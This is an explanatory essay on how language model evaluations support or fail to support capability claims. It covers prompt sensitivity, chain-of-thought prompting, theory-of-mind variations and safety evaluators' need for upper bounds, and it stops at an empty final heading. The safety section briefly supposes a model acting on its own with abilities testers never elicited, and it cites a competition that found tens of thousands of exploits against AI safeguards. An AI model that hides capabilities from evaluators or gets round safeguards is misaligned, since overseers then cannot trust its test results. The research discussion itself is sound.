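# Wedge cases in language model evaluations

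## What an evaluation claims and how one case can contradict it

A language model is a program that continues a passage of text by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next fragment and picking one. An evaluation is a test from which people draw a conclusion about what the model can do or how it will behave. Developers use evaluations to compare models and decide whether to release them, and regulators use them as evidence about risk. The conclusion is usually a short sentence, such as "the model cannot find security flaws in software" or "the model will not help with fraud", and it covers far more inputs than anyone tried.

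A wedge case is an input or setting under which a model's behaviour contradicts a claim based on an evaluation. The term has no settled use in the literature, where researchers call the same thing a counterexample or a sign of under-elicitation, meaning that the testers failed to get the model to show the most it could do. Researchers disagree about what such a case proves. Much of the disagreement arises because people make claims without specifying what they cover, so it helps to see first how a test produces a score and how a score becomes a claim.

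### From prompt to score

Testers first turn a task into a prompt, the text that the model receives. A prompt may contain only a question, or it may also include instructions, a description of a character to play, or a few solved examples to imitate. The model then samples an answer. When the temperature setting is zero, it always picks the most probable next piece of text. At higher temperatures it sometimes picks a less probable one, so two runs of the same prompt can produce different answers, one right and one wrong.

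The model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it the task, manages its context and tools, and collects its answer. The harness may be a few lines of code for a quiz, but it can determine whether an agent, a model that works through many steps with tools, finishes its task at all. A grader (a program, a person or another model) then judges whether the answer counts as a success, and the score is the share of attempts that pass. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. In its example, an agent may end by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader that checks only the agent's statement will pass some failed attempts.

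*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what a reader needs to know to interpret such a score. The list includes the exact identity of the system, including its version and any fine-tuning (further training for some purpose). It also includes the means of access, the temperature, the tools, the budget of tokens or queries, the prompting technique and the evaluator. The test conditions are everything on the list except the model.

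### From score to claim

Let r(m, c) be the success rate of model m on some task under test conditions c. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring method, measures r at one value of c. If a model gets 310 of 500 questions right, then r(m, c) is about 62% for the prompt, temperature, harness and grader used, and any broader claim needs further argument.

An evaluation claim is the wider statement. It concerns a whole set of permitted conditions, C, and a threshold t, the success rate above which people would credit the model with the ability. On questions with four options t has to lie above 25%, since guessing alone yields that much. The claim "m cannot do this task" then means:

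r(m, c) ≤ t for every c in C.

A wedge case is a condition c in C for which r(m, c) exceeds t. One wedge case is enough to contradict the claim, because the claim covers all of C, and failures under other conditions don't change that. Confirming the claim would require searching all of C, which is usually endless. This is the reasoning behind the essayist Gwern Branwen's maxim that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence.

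A single success shows only that r is above zero. Whether it is a wedge case depends on t. Suppose a model breaks into a computer system in 2% of independent attempts. An attacker who can try a hundred times has an 87% chance of getting in at least once (1 − 0.98^100), so a sensible t for the claim "cannot break in" is below 2%. For a claim about translating contracts, where the client gets one translation and signs it, a 2% success rate would count as inability.

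"Can" has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that r(m, c) exceeds t for some c in C, so no single failure refutes it. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) describes an experiment where people talked to a human and a machine and had to pick out the human. When the researchers prompted OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it as the human more often than chance, both among undergraduates and among participants recruited online. Without the persona, it did about as well as the humans in the online group but not among the undergraduates. So GPT-4.5 can pass in the weak sense. Many people take "can" in the strong sense, to mean that r stays above t across all the ordinary ways of setting the task. The run without the persona is a wedge case against that claim, this time one where performance falls.

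A claim that a model "will not" do something is about its behavior. Here r(m, c) is the rate at which the model does the unwanted thing, C is the range of settings in which it will be used, and t is usually close to zero because use is heavy. At one lapse in 10,000 requests, a model that receives a million requests a day lapses about a hundred times a day. A model may be able to write a fraudulent email but decline almost every time. "Cannot" is then false, although "will not" is nearly true, and a tester who reports only the refusals has given no evidence for "cannot".

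Published work often leaves C and t unstated. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) objects that researchers report benchmark results as if they were the same as general capabilities. If a score did reflect a general ability, it should agree with scores on tests of similar phenomena. Among the benchmark papers that reviewers coded for *Measuring what Matters* (2025), 160 made this comparison and 294 did not. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that authors state the intended interpretation, the population, how the test is administered and the decision it will serve before they treat a difference in scores as a difference in ability, which amounts to fixing C and t in advance. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) holds that stronger claims need more evidence, and that even a well-supported claim about ability does not establish that a benchmark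 result will hold in practice.

A defender of the claim can dispute a wedge case in several ways. They may deny that c belongs in C, perhaps because no ordinary user would write such a prompt. They may doubt the measurement, arguing that the grader marked wrong answers as correct or that the tester ran the prompt once and got lucky. Or they may accept the measurement but deny that the success was the model's own, because the tester's wording revealed the answer. A defender could raise any of these objections in a 2022 argument about a model that is now long obsolete.

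### GPT-3 and the nonsense questions

In 2022, The Economist published *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, an essay in which the cognitive scientist printed nine questions that he and his colleague David Bender had put to OpenAI's GPT-3. Asked when someone had transported the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt for the second time, GPT-3 answered October 2016. Asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, it answered toast and fruit. It also answered that the Andromeda galaxy would break into an infinite number of parts if a grain of salt fell on it. Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless" because GPT-3 "has no idea that it has no idea" what it is saying, and he held that there are no concepts behind its prose. He argued that most users miss this because they ask easy questions whose answers are already in published text.

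Let m be GPT-3, and let success mean that the model notices that a question makes no sense. Let c₀ be the condition Hofstadter and Bender used, in which they gave no warning that nonsense was coming. GPT-3 succeeded on none of the nine printed questions. This is fair evidence that r(GPT-3, c₀) was low for questions of this type, but it is not a measured rate, because Hofstadter and Bender present the exchanges as samples from a larger stock of amusing probes, and the essay gives neither a full prompt nor a temperature. Hofstadter's claim went much further. If the model has no concepts and no sense of its own ignorance, then no way of asking should help, and C includes every prompt that does not simply supply the answers.

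A LessWrong user who posts as "rictic" soon tried a different prompt. Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, gives the wording. The prompt announced a series of questions and instructed GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense and to answer any question about "something that actually happened". With this prompt, rictic claimed, GPT-3 could often tell meaningful questions from nonsensical ones. rictic had changed only the conditions, from c₀ to a new c₁. If r(GPT-3, c₁) is high and c₁ belongs in C, Hofstadter's "cannot" claim is false.

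Nick Cammarata of OpenAI had used this device in 2020, before the dispute, after Kevin Lacker found that GPT-3 would answer nonsense questions such as how many eyes the sun has. Cammarata added a prelude to the prompt in which a "brilliant AI" answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense. In his view, GPT-3 was predicting what the AI in the conversation would say rather than trying to be right, and nothing in Lacker's version indicated that this AI might object. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a larger trial of the same idea, at temperature zero and with more solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3 correctly sorted 14 of 15 nonsense questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones. The average of the two rates is about 87%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

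A flaw in the trial also slightly inflates the result. GPT-3 first rejected a question about how a computer hard drive works. The experimenter noticed that both examples beginning with "How" were nonsense, added two sensible ones, asked again and counted the item as correct. Other errors were similar. The prompt contained a nonsense question about rainbows and Hawaii, and GPT-3 later rejected the sensible question of why Hawaii has so many rainbows. Such errors suggest that the model was partly matching surface features of the examples.

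A better objection on Hofstadter's side is that the warning makes the task much easier. If one question in a thousand is nonsense in ordinary text, a reader needs evidence about 4,000 times more likely to appear in nonsense than in sense to become 80% sure that a given question is nonsense. If a warning raises the starting odds to even, evidence four times more likely is enough. Crude cues can supply that much, such as the fact that galaxies and grains of salt are rarely mentioned in the same sentence. A model with no grasp of galaxies might therefore do well under c₁, and its success would be weak evidence about concepts. c₁ still belongs in C, unlike a prompt that lists the nonsense questions. But r has to include the model's treatment of odd but sensible questions, because crude cues mislead on those and because a model that replied "yo be real" to everything would catch all the nonsense.

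Davis ran a test of that kind in June 2022. He suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and he predicted that it would dismiss questions that were meaningful but unusual. He also saw a fault in rictic's prompt, because people naturally say "yo be real" to a question nobody could be expected to answer, as well as to a nonsensical one. His own prompt therefore offered three responses: the answer if GPT-3 could give it, "I don't know" if the question was meaningful but the answer unknown, and "yo be real" if the question was nonsense. He included a solved example of each, using Hofstadter and Bender's question about pieces of sound in a cumulonimbus cloud as the nonsense example.

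He then asked the model some twenty-five questions and published every answer. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when he asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system and whether any Dutch landscape paintings hang within a mile of a hot dog stand. It answered "I don't know" to many easy questions, including whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the Iliad. It gave a real answer seven times and was right five times. One of its two errors was to say that there would be a solar eclipse over Buffalo on 7 April 2024, right after correctly saying that there would be one on 8 April. Davis concluded from this very small sample that GPT-3 seemed to do better than chance at telling his three categories apart, but that it was certainly not reliable. When he ran some of the questions with rictic's exact wording, GPT-3 repeated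 its "yo be real" replies but gave wrong answers where it had previously said "I don't know".

Davis's result is limited evidence for either side. Nearly all his questions were sensible, so he measured false alarms and hardly tested whether GPT-3 could detect nonsense. His prompt was also a new condition, c₂, and a low r there cannot cancel a high r at c₁. His test does change what should count as a high r at c₁. If t is any reliability better than chance, results from the 2020 and 2022 prompts contradict Hofstadter's claim. If t is the reliability one would expect of a person who understands the questions, nobody in the exchange showed GPT-3 reaching it. Hofstadter never said which he meant, but "no concepts" suggests the lower threshold, and on that reading he was probably wrong.

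*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) later found Davis's pattern in a more controlled setting. Wagner gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, real questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false assumption. Without any added instruction, the model contested none of the false assumptions. When told to point out any false assumption, it contested 74% of them but also 57% of the sound questions, which is about 59% correct when averaged as before. A second small model, Qwen2.5-7B, contested sound questions slightly more often than faulty ones. Wagner thinks the instruction shifts the model's threshold for objecting without helping it recognize when to object. These false assumptions are much subtler than a bridge crossing Egypt, so the figures can't be applied to GPT-3, but they show that a warning can look impressive if it isn't also tested on sound questions.

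Wagner then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and added the instruction only when the probe flagged a question as suspect. Llama now contested 42% of false assumptions and 14% of sound questions. Its internal activity evidently contained some of the information it had failed to use to tell the two apart. Using that information required an external probe, however, so it is debatable whether the success is the model's own.

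Hofstadter's evidence does support the more modest claim that GPT-3 did not object to nonsense unless someone invited it to. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) treats this as a failing in its own right, in which models that can detect a faulty question when explicitly prompted often answer it anyway when they get no hint. This failing may matter more to people who rely on a model in their daily work than the ability to detect faulty questions does, since they rarely know in advance which of their questions are faulty.

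Later models handle the original nine questions without help. In one published transcript, the free version of ChatGPT rejected the premise of every question without being warned about nonsense, although the user had given it standing instructions to be duller and more useful. The questions and the commentary on them had been online for some time, so the model may have been trained on both. A fresh set of questions is better evidence. In 2026 Arena, which publishes rankings of models, reported on BullshitBench v2, a set of 100 nonsense questions that use real terminology from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Across 88 configurations, the rate of clear objection ranged from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The top score deserves slightly less trust because Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models that graded the answers, and Carro and colleagues advise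 against letting a model judge itself or related models. Extended reasoning lowered the rate for several model families, so here too r depended on c as well as on m.

None of this refutes Hofstadter's claim about GPT-3, because a wedge case against a claim about one model has to come from that model. He had also allowed that later systems combining language with perception and action might come to recognise absurd inputs.

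## The view that one success refutes "cannot"

People who tried GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 soon published its failures. Gwern Branwen, who had been writing prompts for it since June, thought many of these failures were the tester's rather than the model's. In July 2020 he wrote that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. He wanted critics to ask "not whether a given prompt works, but whether any prompt works".

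He blamed poor prompts, too few examples and bad sampling settings. GPT-3 continues whatever kind of text the prompt resembles, so a bare question about how many eyes a horse has may get the next line of a knock-knock joke. Examples can clarify the task, but they can also mislead. In French-to-English translation, a plain template with no examples beat OpenAI's own ten-example prompt, apparently because the ten examples looked like a narrative to continue. Sampling settings can also cause errors that don't reflect what the model has learned. If GPT-3 gives the right answer a probability of 60%, it answers correctly every time at temperature zero but is wrong in four runs out of ten at temperature one.

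Branwen also recounts that Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus looked for questions GPT-3 would get wrong by screening candidates with AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a modified GPT-3. Douglas Summers-Stay then put the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, and it solved half of them. It still failed the other half, but a reader of the original list could not have known which questions GPT-3 could solve.

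One wedge case refutes "cannot", as one counterexample refutes any universal claim, while a failure counts only against the condition that produced it. If the evidence is treated as a matter of degree, the asymmetry is weaker but remains. Suppose a model with some ability shows it under 30% of the prompts a competent tester would write, and a model without the ability passes by luck 1% of the time. One success then multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 30. One failure multiplies them by 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71, so it takes roughly ten failures to cancel one success. This assumes the failures are independent, and ten variants of the same bad prompt may provide little more evidence than one.

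On these figures, failures are still some evidence of inability, and Branwen treats them that way. Before he considers that a model may never solve a problem, he rules out a prompt too long for the model's memory, a badly written prompt, noisy sampling, and an encoding that hides the letters or digits the model needs. When he tested GPT-3 on parity (whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones), he looked at the probabilities behind the answers and found that they stayed almost exactly 50:50 however many examples he added. That is much better evidence of inability than a few wrong answers, though another prompt might still have worked.

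### "Let's think step by step"

The best-known case in the view's favour comes from adding one sentence to a prompt. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, gave arithmetic word problems to text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. In the baseline condition, they asked for the answer straight away. In the other, they added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then fed the question and reasoning back to it with a phrase asking for the final number. The score rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM improved by similar amounts.

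A tester who had stopped at 17.7% and reported that the model could not do arithmetic in several steps would have been wrong. The success also looks genuine. The model ran at temperature zero, so there were no lucky draws, and the added sentence contains no information about any particular problem. Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen wordings on MultiArith, including some that discouraged reasoning or had nothing to do with it:

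| Text added after the question | Score on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| (nothing) | 17.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| It's a beautiful day. | 13.1% |

Reporting the best of sixteen wordings slightly overstates its effect, but another wording, "First,", did almost as well. The sentence made little difference on easy arithmetic, lowered the score on one commonsense test from 68.8% to 64.6%, and did not help small models. This suggests that it drew on something the larger models already had.

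The model could score higher than 78.7%. It reached 93.0% when given eight solved examples that included the reasoning, but only 33.8% with eight examples that gave just the answers. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes an automated search for a better sentence, which found a longer one that raised the two scores to 82.0% and 43.0%.

The trick is now mostly obsolete. Developers train reasoning models to work through intermediate steps before they answer, in effect moving the help from c into m. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to its o-series models, says the instruction is unnecessary and can sometimes hurt performance. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, measured its effect on 198 PhD-level science questions. Compared with a request for a direct answer, the instruction improved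 o3-mini's performance by 2.9% and o4-mini's by 3.1%, lowered Gemini Flash 2.5's by 3.3%, and took 20 to 80% more time. Even for older models, the benefit was narrow. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, which analyses more than 100 papers, finds large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. The episode is good evidence that a simple change of prompt can overturn a "cannot" claim, but only weak evidence that such a change exists for any given failure today.

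### Old failures and present systems

Branwen objected to generalising from one prompt to all prompts, while Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, objects to generalising from one model to its successors. Bowman, then a researcher at New York University, uses "underclaiming" to mean scholarly claims that imply the best current systems are much less capable than they are.

His main example is a 2017 experiment by Jia and Liang, who wrote a simple algorithm that altered the passages in a reading test called SQuAD. People could still answer the questions, but the best system in the experiment fell from 81 to 39 on F1, a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 on the same altered passages, with about half the error of the 2017 system. Yet later papers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems",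 often without naming the model that had failed.

Slow publication produces a milder form of the same mistake. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers that analysed pretrained language models, all from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT, a Google model from 2018. On one commonsense test, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Anyone surveying such literature would compare the newest systems' successes with older systems' weaknesses, and might well disbelieve the successes.

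Hostile inputs also mislead when researchers select them because a model fails on them. Some researchers pay people to find questions that a chosen model gets wrong, and build a test set from only those questions. If the model ever makes a mistake, they can build a set on which it scores zero. Bowman points out that they could do the same to a careful human, because people disagree with the majority answer on some items. A score of zero on such a set results from how the researchers chose the items, so it can't serve as a measure of ability.

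Bowman thinks these errors do practical harm. A company that sees its system working has little reason to trust researchers who insist that it understands nothing, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Governments and researchers will also prepare badly for powerful systems if they underestimate present ones. He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is significantly weaker than the state of the art, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. He applies the rule only to failures because developers try to reproduce successes and remove failures in the next generation. This asymmetry is over time, while Branwen's is over prompts, but it is an empirical tendency and has exceptions. Bowman also says that hype is still a real problem.

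Published evaluations still lag behind the best available models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models between 2022 and early 2026, and placed the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time. That gap is roughly 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

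The size of the gap is less certain than its existence, since most papers don't say when testing took place and the researchers had to estimate the date. Among the 746 papers that did give a date and had a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor also failed to confirm a planned hypothesis about "valence asymmetry", so the audit does not establish that the problem is worse for unfavourable results than for favourable ones, a difference that Bowman's argument might lead readers to expect. They didn't rerun any of the tests, and some of the reported failures would presumably recur on the best current models.

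### Why safety evaluators need an upper bound

People who test models for dangerous abilities hold the view most firmly, because they need to know that the highest success rate any user could get from a model, r*, is below the rate at which the ability becomes dangerous, t. The user may draw on any prompts, tools and further training available to them. Each test gives r(m, c) for one condition, and r* is at least as high as the highest of these results. More testing can therefore raise the lower bound on r*, but it can't provide an upper bound.

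Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that completing a task "conclusively establishes" a capability, while failing to elicit one is not in itself strong evidence that it is absent. Their main reason is that nobody has a principled method for telling whether a tester has elicited a model's best performance. They cite Project Naptime, in which a new harness greatly raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on a test of exploiting software flaws.

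Barnett and Thiergart accept one way to establish an upper bound, at least for misuse. If the evaluators are better than any attacker at eliciting dangerous abilities, then attackers will probably also fail to find what the evaluators missed. Evaluators can have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it for the dangerous task. These advantages disappear if someone steals the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators could match a hostile state in any case. The argument also doesn't cover a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had elicited.

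Official assessments now use similar language. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, write that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. This goes further than Branwen's maxim, under which a tester only has to say "we don't know", because adding safeguards also requires judging that wrongly assuming inability would be worse than adding them.

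The usual remedy is a margin. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds and deciding conservatively. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives GPT-2 as a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It asks developers to show a large margin when they rely on a model's inability, because better harnesses may later make the model more dangerous. This seems right, but it means accepting that bad enough failures can support "cannot" after all. The size of the margin needed depends on a forecast of how much elicitation will improve, which the test can't provide.

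### What a success has to show

The argument works only if the success would happen again. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a stable pattern across similar items, and warns that one failed item may reflect unstable generation, ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer. A single passed item can have the same causes. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for the probability of a correct answer. Below the lower one, which is close to zero, a task is effectively impossible for the model. The higher one separates stable capability from "lucky guesses". Many tasks fall between the two, where one success refutes "never" but establishes little else. Kojima and colleagues have stronger evidence than a single striking transcript, because their gain holds across whole test sets and on two companies' models.

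Even a repeatable success shows only that an ability exists, not that it is reliable. The model text-davinci-002 scored 78.7% on MultiArith, so it still got about one problem in five wrong, and it failed most of GSM8K. Meincke and colleagues asked each question 25 times, which let them separate average performance from consistency. Step-by-step prompting raised the average scores of the five older, non-reasoning models, but for three of them it reduced the share of questions they got right every time, by 17.2% for Gemini Pro 1.5. Barnett and Thiergart, despite using the word "conclusively", also accept that it is unclear how far a capability shown in one context carries over to another.

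Defenders of the view can reply that when an ability is dangerous, a single success is enough to matter. An attacker chooses the prompt and, as with the 2% break-in rate discussed earlier, can make up for a low success rate by trying again. Bowman's complaint about hostile inputs also loses its force here, since an attacker would use such inputs. The Singapore document cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 deployed AI systems. That total doesn't measure how those systems treat ordinary users, but it refutes any claim that the safeguards can't be broken.

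The reply is persuasive where each attempt takes little time or effort and the attacker can tell which ones worked, as is often the case with software exploits. It is much less persuasive when a novice asks for a laboratory protocol, can't distinguish a sound one from a subtly wrong one, and may lose weeks on each attempt. If only one protocol in fifty is sound, the model has the ability, but that novice may get very little from it. An expert who can quickly discard the other forty-nine would get much more, so the same success rate can fall below t for one user and above it for another.

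## The view that an ability must survive rewording

If a pupil answers 3 × 7 and 5 × 5 correctly but cannot work out 213 × 261, a teacher will suspect that the pupil has memorised a table. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, uses a similar example to argue that one failure by a machine can outweigh a hundred successes. The machine would score above 99% on those 101 questions, yet the failure suggests that it has no general method for multiplying.

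A wedge case here challenges the claim that a model "can" do something in the strong sense, so it is an ordinary rewording under which r(m, c) falls to t or below. This doesn't contradict Branwen's maxim, because he asks whether any prompt brings out an ability, while Ullman asks what produced the successes.

Suppose a model with a general method passes a slightly reworded question 95% of the time, and a model that has learned only the familiar version passes it 10% of the time. Both nearly always pass the familiar version, so a hundred successes on it barely distinguish them. One failure on the reworded question multiplies the odds that the model has learned only the familiar version by 18 (0.90/0.05), and one success multiplies the odds that it has a general method by 9.5. Both results are informative because the two explanations predict different pass rates on the reworded question. The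 rewording must also keep the difficulty the same. Ullman's multiplication example doesn't, since many people who understand multiplication would get 213 × 261 wrong in their heads.

Some people who expect prompts to hide abilities accept the same standard. The blogger nost (2021) argues in *larger language models may disappoint you* that prompting usually underestimates what a model knows, but that a prompt that works on every variation of a task would show that the model can do it. nost adds that a prompt tests both whether the model can guess which task the tester has in mind and whether it can do that task. A model may therefore fail a reworded prompt because the request is less clear.

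### GPT-3 and the grape juice

Marcus and Davis (2020) published the results of 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. OpenAI had refused them access, so Douglas Summers-Stay ran the prompts for them, most at two sampling settings. Many prompts were the start of a short story for GPT-3 to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it, smells nothing and drinks it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead."

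Marcus and Davis conceded in MIT Technology Review's *GPT-3, Bloviator* that a different prompt could fix this. When they asked GPT-3 to judge whether mixtures were dangerous and gave it two options, it chose the safe one. They objected that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. That is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3, but it doesn't show whether GPT-3 had the relevant knowledge. The success is also weak evidence that it did, because a guess between two options is right half the time.

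The screening on AI Dungeon limits what the results can show. Marcus and Davis say they designed the items to be difficult, dropped those that the game answered reasonably and kept no record of them. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers among the remaining results, and called these numbers "essentially meaningless".

Critics objected that the selection makes the list misleading. There could have been a hundred discarded successes for every failure on it. If AI Dungeon had behaved exactly like the GPT-3 that Summers-Stay used, almost everything left would have been a failure, so the even split partly measures the difference between the two systems. Critics also disputed the marking. In one story, a diner without a spoon tries to drink soup using eyeglasses, and GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share his spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because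 nobody does that in a restaurant. But the story was already odd, so an odd continuation was a reasonable prediction.

These objections don't apply to some comparisons within the list, because those comparisons don't depend on how often GPT-3 failed. Four versions of the juice story differ only in what the person adds to the glass. At temperature zero, the drinker ended up in hospital after adding bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and died after adding grape juice. Marcus and Davis counted the bleach answer as a success. But the story ended badly in all four versions, even with grape juice, so the bleach answer is poor evidence that GPT-3 knew anything about bleach.

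Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, ran 80 of the items on text-davinci-002, the model used in Kojima and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers, a success rate of 50%, up from 45%. They sampled each item only once, at a temperature of 0.7, so the difference could easily be chance. The blogger Scott Alexander had reported a larger improvement after trying six of the 2020 failures and getting four correct answers. Davis and Marcus pointed out that retesting only old failures can't detect deterioration, and GPT-3 had become worse on some items. In 2020 it correctly said that seven frogs were on a log after two of six had left and three had joined, but in 2022 it said five.

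### Theory of mind and the transparent bag

Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what other people know, want and believe. They often test it in children with a false-belief task, a story in which a character believes something the child knows is false. In February 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported that GPT-3.5 did about as well on such tasks as nine-year-olds. He concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the standard tests don't measure it.

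Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, took Kosinski's stories and altered them. In one original, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate", and reads the label. GPT-3.5 then had to complete a sentence about what she believes is inside, and it correctly gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. One altered version runs, in close paraphrase:

> A bag is full of popcorn and contains no chocolate. The bag is made of transparent plastic, so anyone can see the contents. Yet its label says "chocolate" and not "popcorn". Sam finds the bag. She has never seen it before. She reads the label.

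GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" 95% and "popcorn" 0%. Ullman made three other changes to the story and tested each with two sentences for the model to complete:

| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" after "She believes that the bag is full of" | Probability of "chocolate" after "She loves eating" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 82% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
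| A friend has told Sam it holds popcorn, and she believes the friend | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |

The second sentence gave a better result for the transparent bag, where "popcorn" led with 58%. Ullman had at first reported an error there too, but he traced it to an accidental double space in his prompt, which made "chocolate" the more likely answer at 53%. An ability that depends on a blank space is unreliable, but the episode also shows that testers can create part of an apparent wedge case by mistake.

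The items also vary in quality. If Sam can't read and can't see into the bag, she has no basis for a belief about what is in it, but the sentence only makes sense if she has one. A story about a cat avoids this problem. Mark moves the cat from a basket to a box while John is out, and both men later return to the room. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket, even though he moved it himself.

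Ullman concluded that GPT-3.5 probably had nothing like theory of mind. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, offer a narrower explanation for the failure on the transparent container version. They changed the text in small steps to test different hypotheses, and their results suggest that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. A model with this problem could still keep track of beliefs if told what Sam had seen. Failure on a near copy shows that some step in the reasoning failed, but it takes further tests to find out which one.

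In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) revised his tests in response to such criticism. He added control stories in which the character's belief is true, because a model that assumes the character is wrong can pass a false-belief task. Each of his 40 tasks had eight stories with two prompts each, and a model had to answer all 16 prompts correctly to solve the task. The latest GPT-3 model, which had solved 93% of the tasks in his first version, solved 20% of the revised ones. GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of six-year-olds in earlier studies.

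The new scoring rule exaggerates the difference between these models. If errors were independent, a model that solved 20% of the tasks would have answered about 90% of the prompts correctly, and one that solved 75% would have answered about 98% correctly. Errors probably cluster on particular stories, so these estimates are rough. GPT-4 also did well on a control much like one of Ullman's changes, in which a cousin tells Sam about the popcorn and Sam believes the cousin. In 99.6% of samples, GPT-4 had Sam report a bag of popcorn.

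Ullman had argued in advance that passing his variations would not settle whether a model has theory of mind. He wrote that people judge minds partly by the process behind the behaviour. They may ignore a recorded "have a nice day", although it would be rude to ignore a person who said it and meant it. He also declined to publish a systematic way of generating variations, because developers could train models on the results. This is a fair worry, since a model trained on the variations would pass them whether or not it had theory of mind. But if failing a fresh variation lowers the odds that a model has theory of mind, then passing one must raise them. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) make a more testable request, asking experimenters to add controls for associative learning and to build a case from several kinds of evidence, as researchers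 do with animals.

### New numbers and irrelevant remarks

Ullman's eight items are too few to show how often small changes cause failures. For GSM-Symbolic, a more systematic test from 2024, researchers at Apple turned 100 questions from GSM8K, the harder of the two arithmetic tests discussed earlier, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions, although GPT-4o hardly changed. In a second experiment, the researchers added irrelevant remarks to the questions, and scores fell by up to 65%. One question asked how many kiwis a man had picked over three days and mentioned that five of them were a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five.

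A small drop of three or four points in one model may be due to chance, because the original score is based on only 100 questions. A model with a true success rate of 80% can easily score anywhere from 72% to 88% on that many questions. Drops across many models are stronger evidence, but not as strong as they seem, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, in which case a lower score would not show that a model had memorised the old questions.

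Even changes unrelated to the task can substantially change scores. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) found that the prompt format and the method of scoring answers changed results by up to 19%. To show that an alteration matters, a tester should compare its effect with that of rewordings that leave the task unchanged. Chance and formatting are unlikely to explain the largest drops in the kiwi experiment, though those drops may partly reflect a reasonable assumption that a question includes only relevant details.

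### Impossible beams

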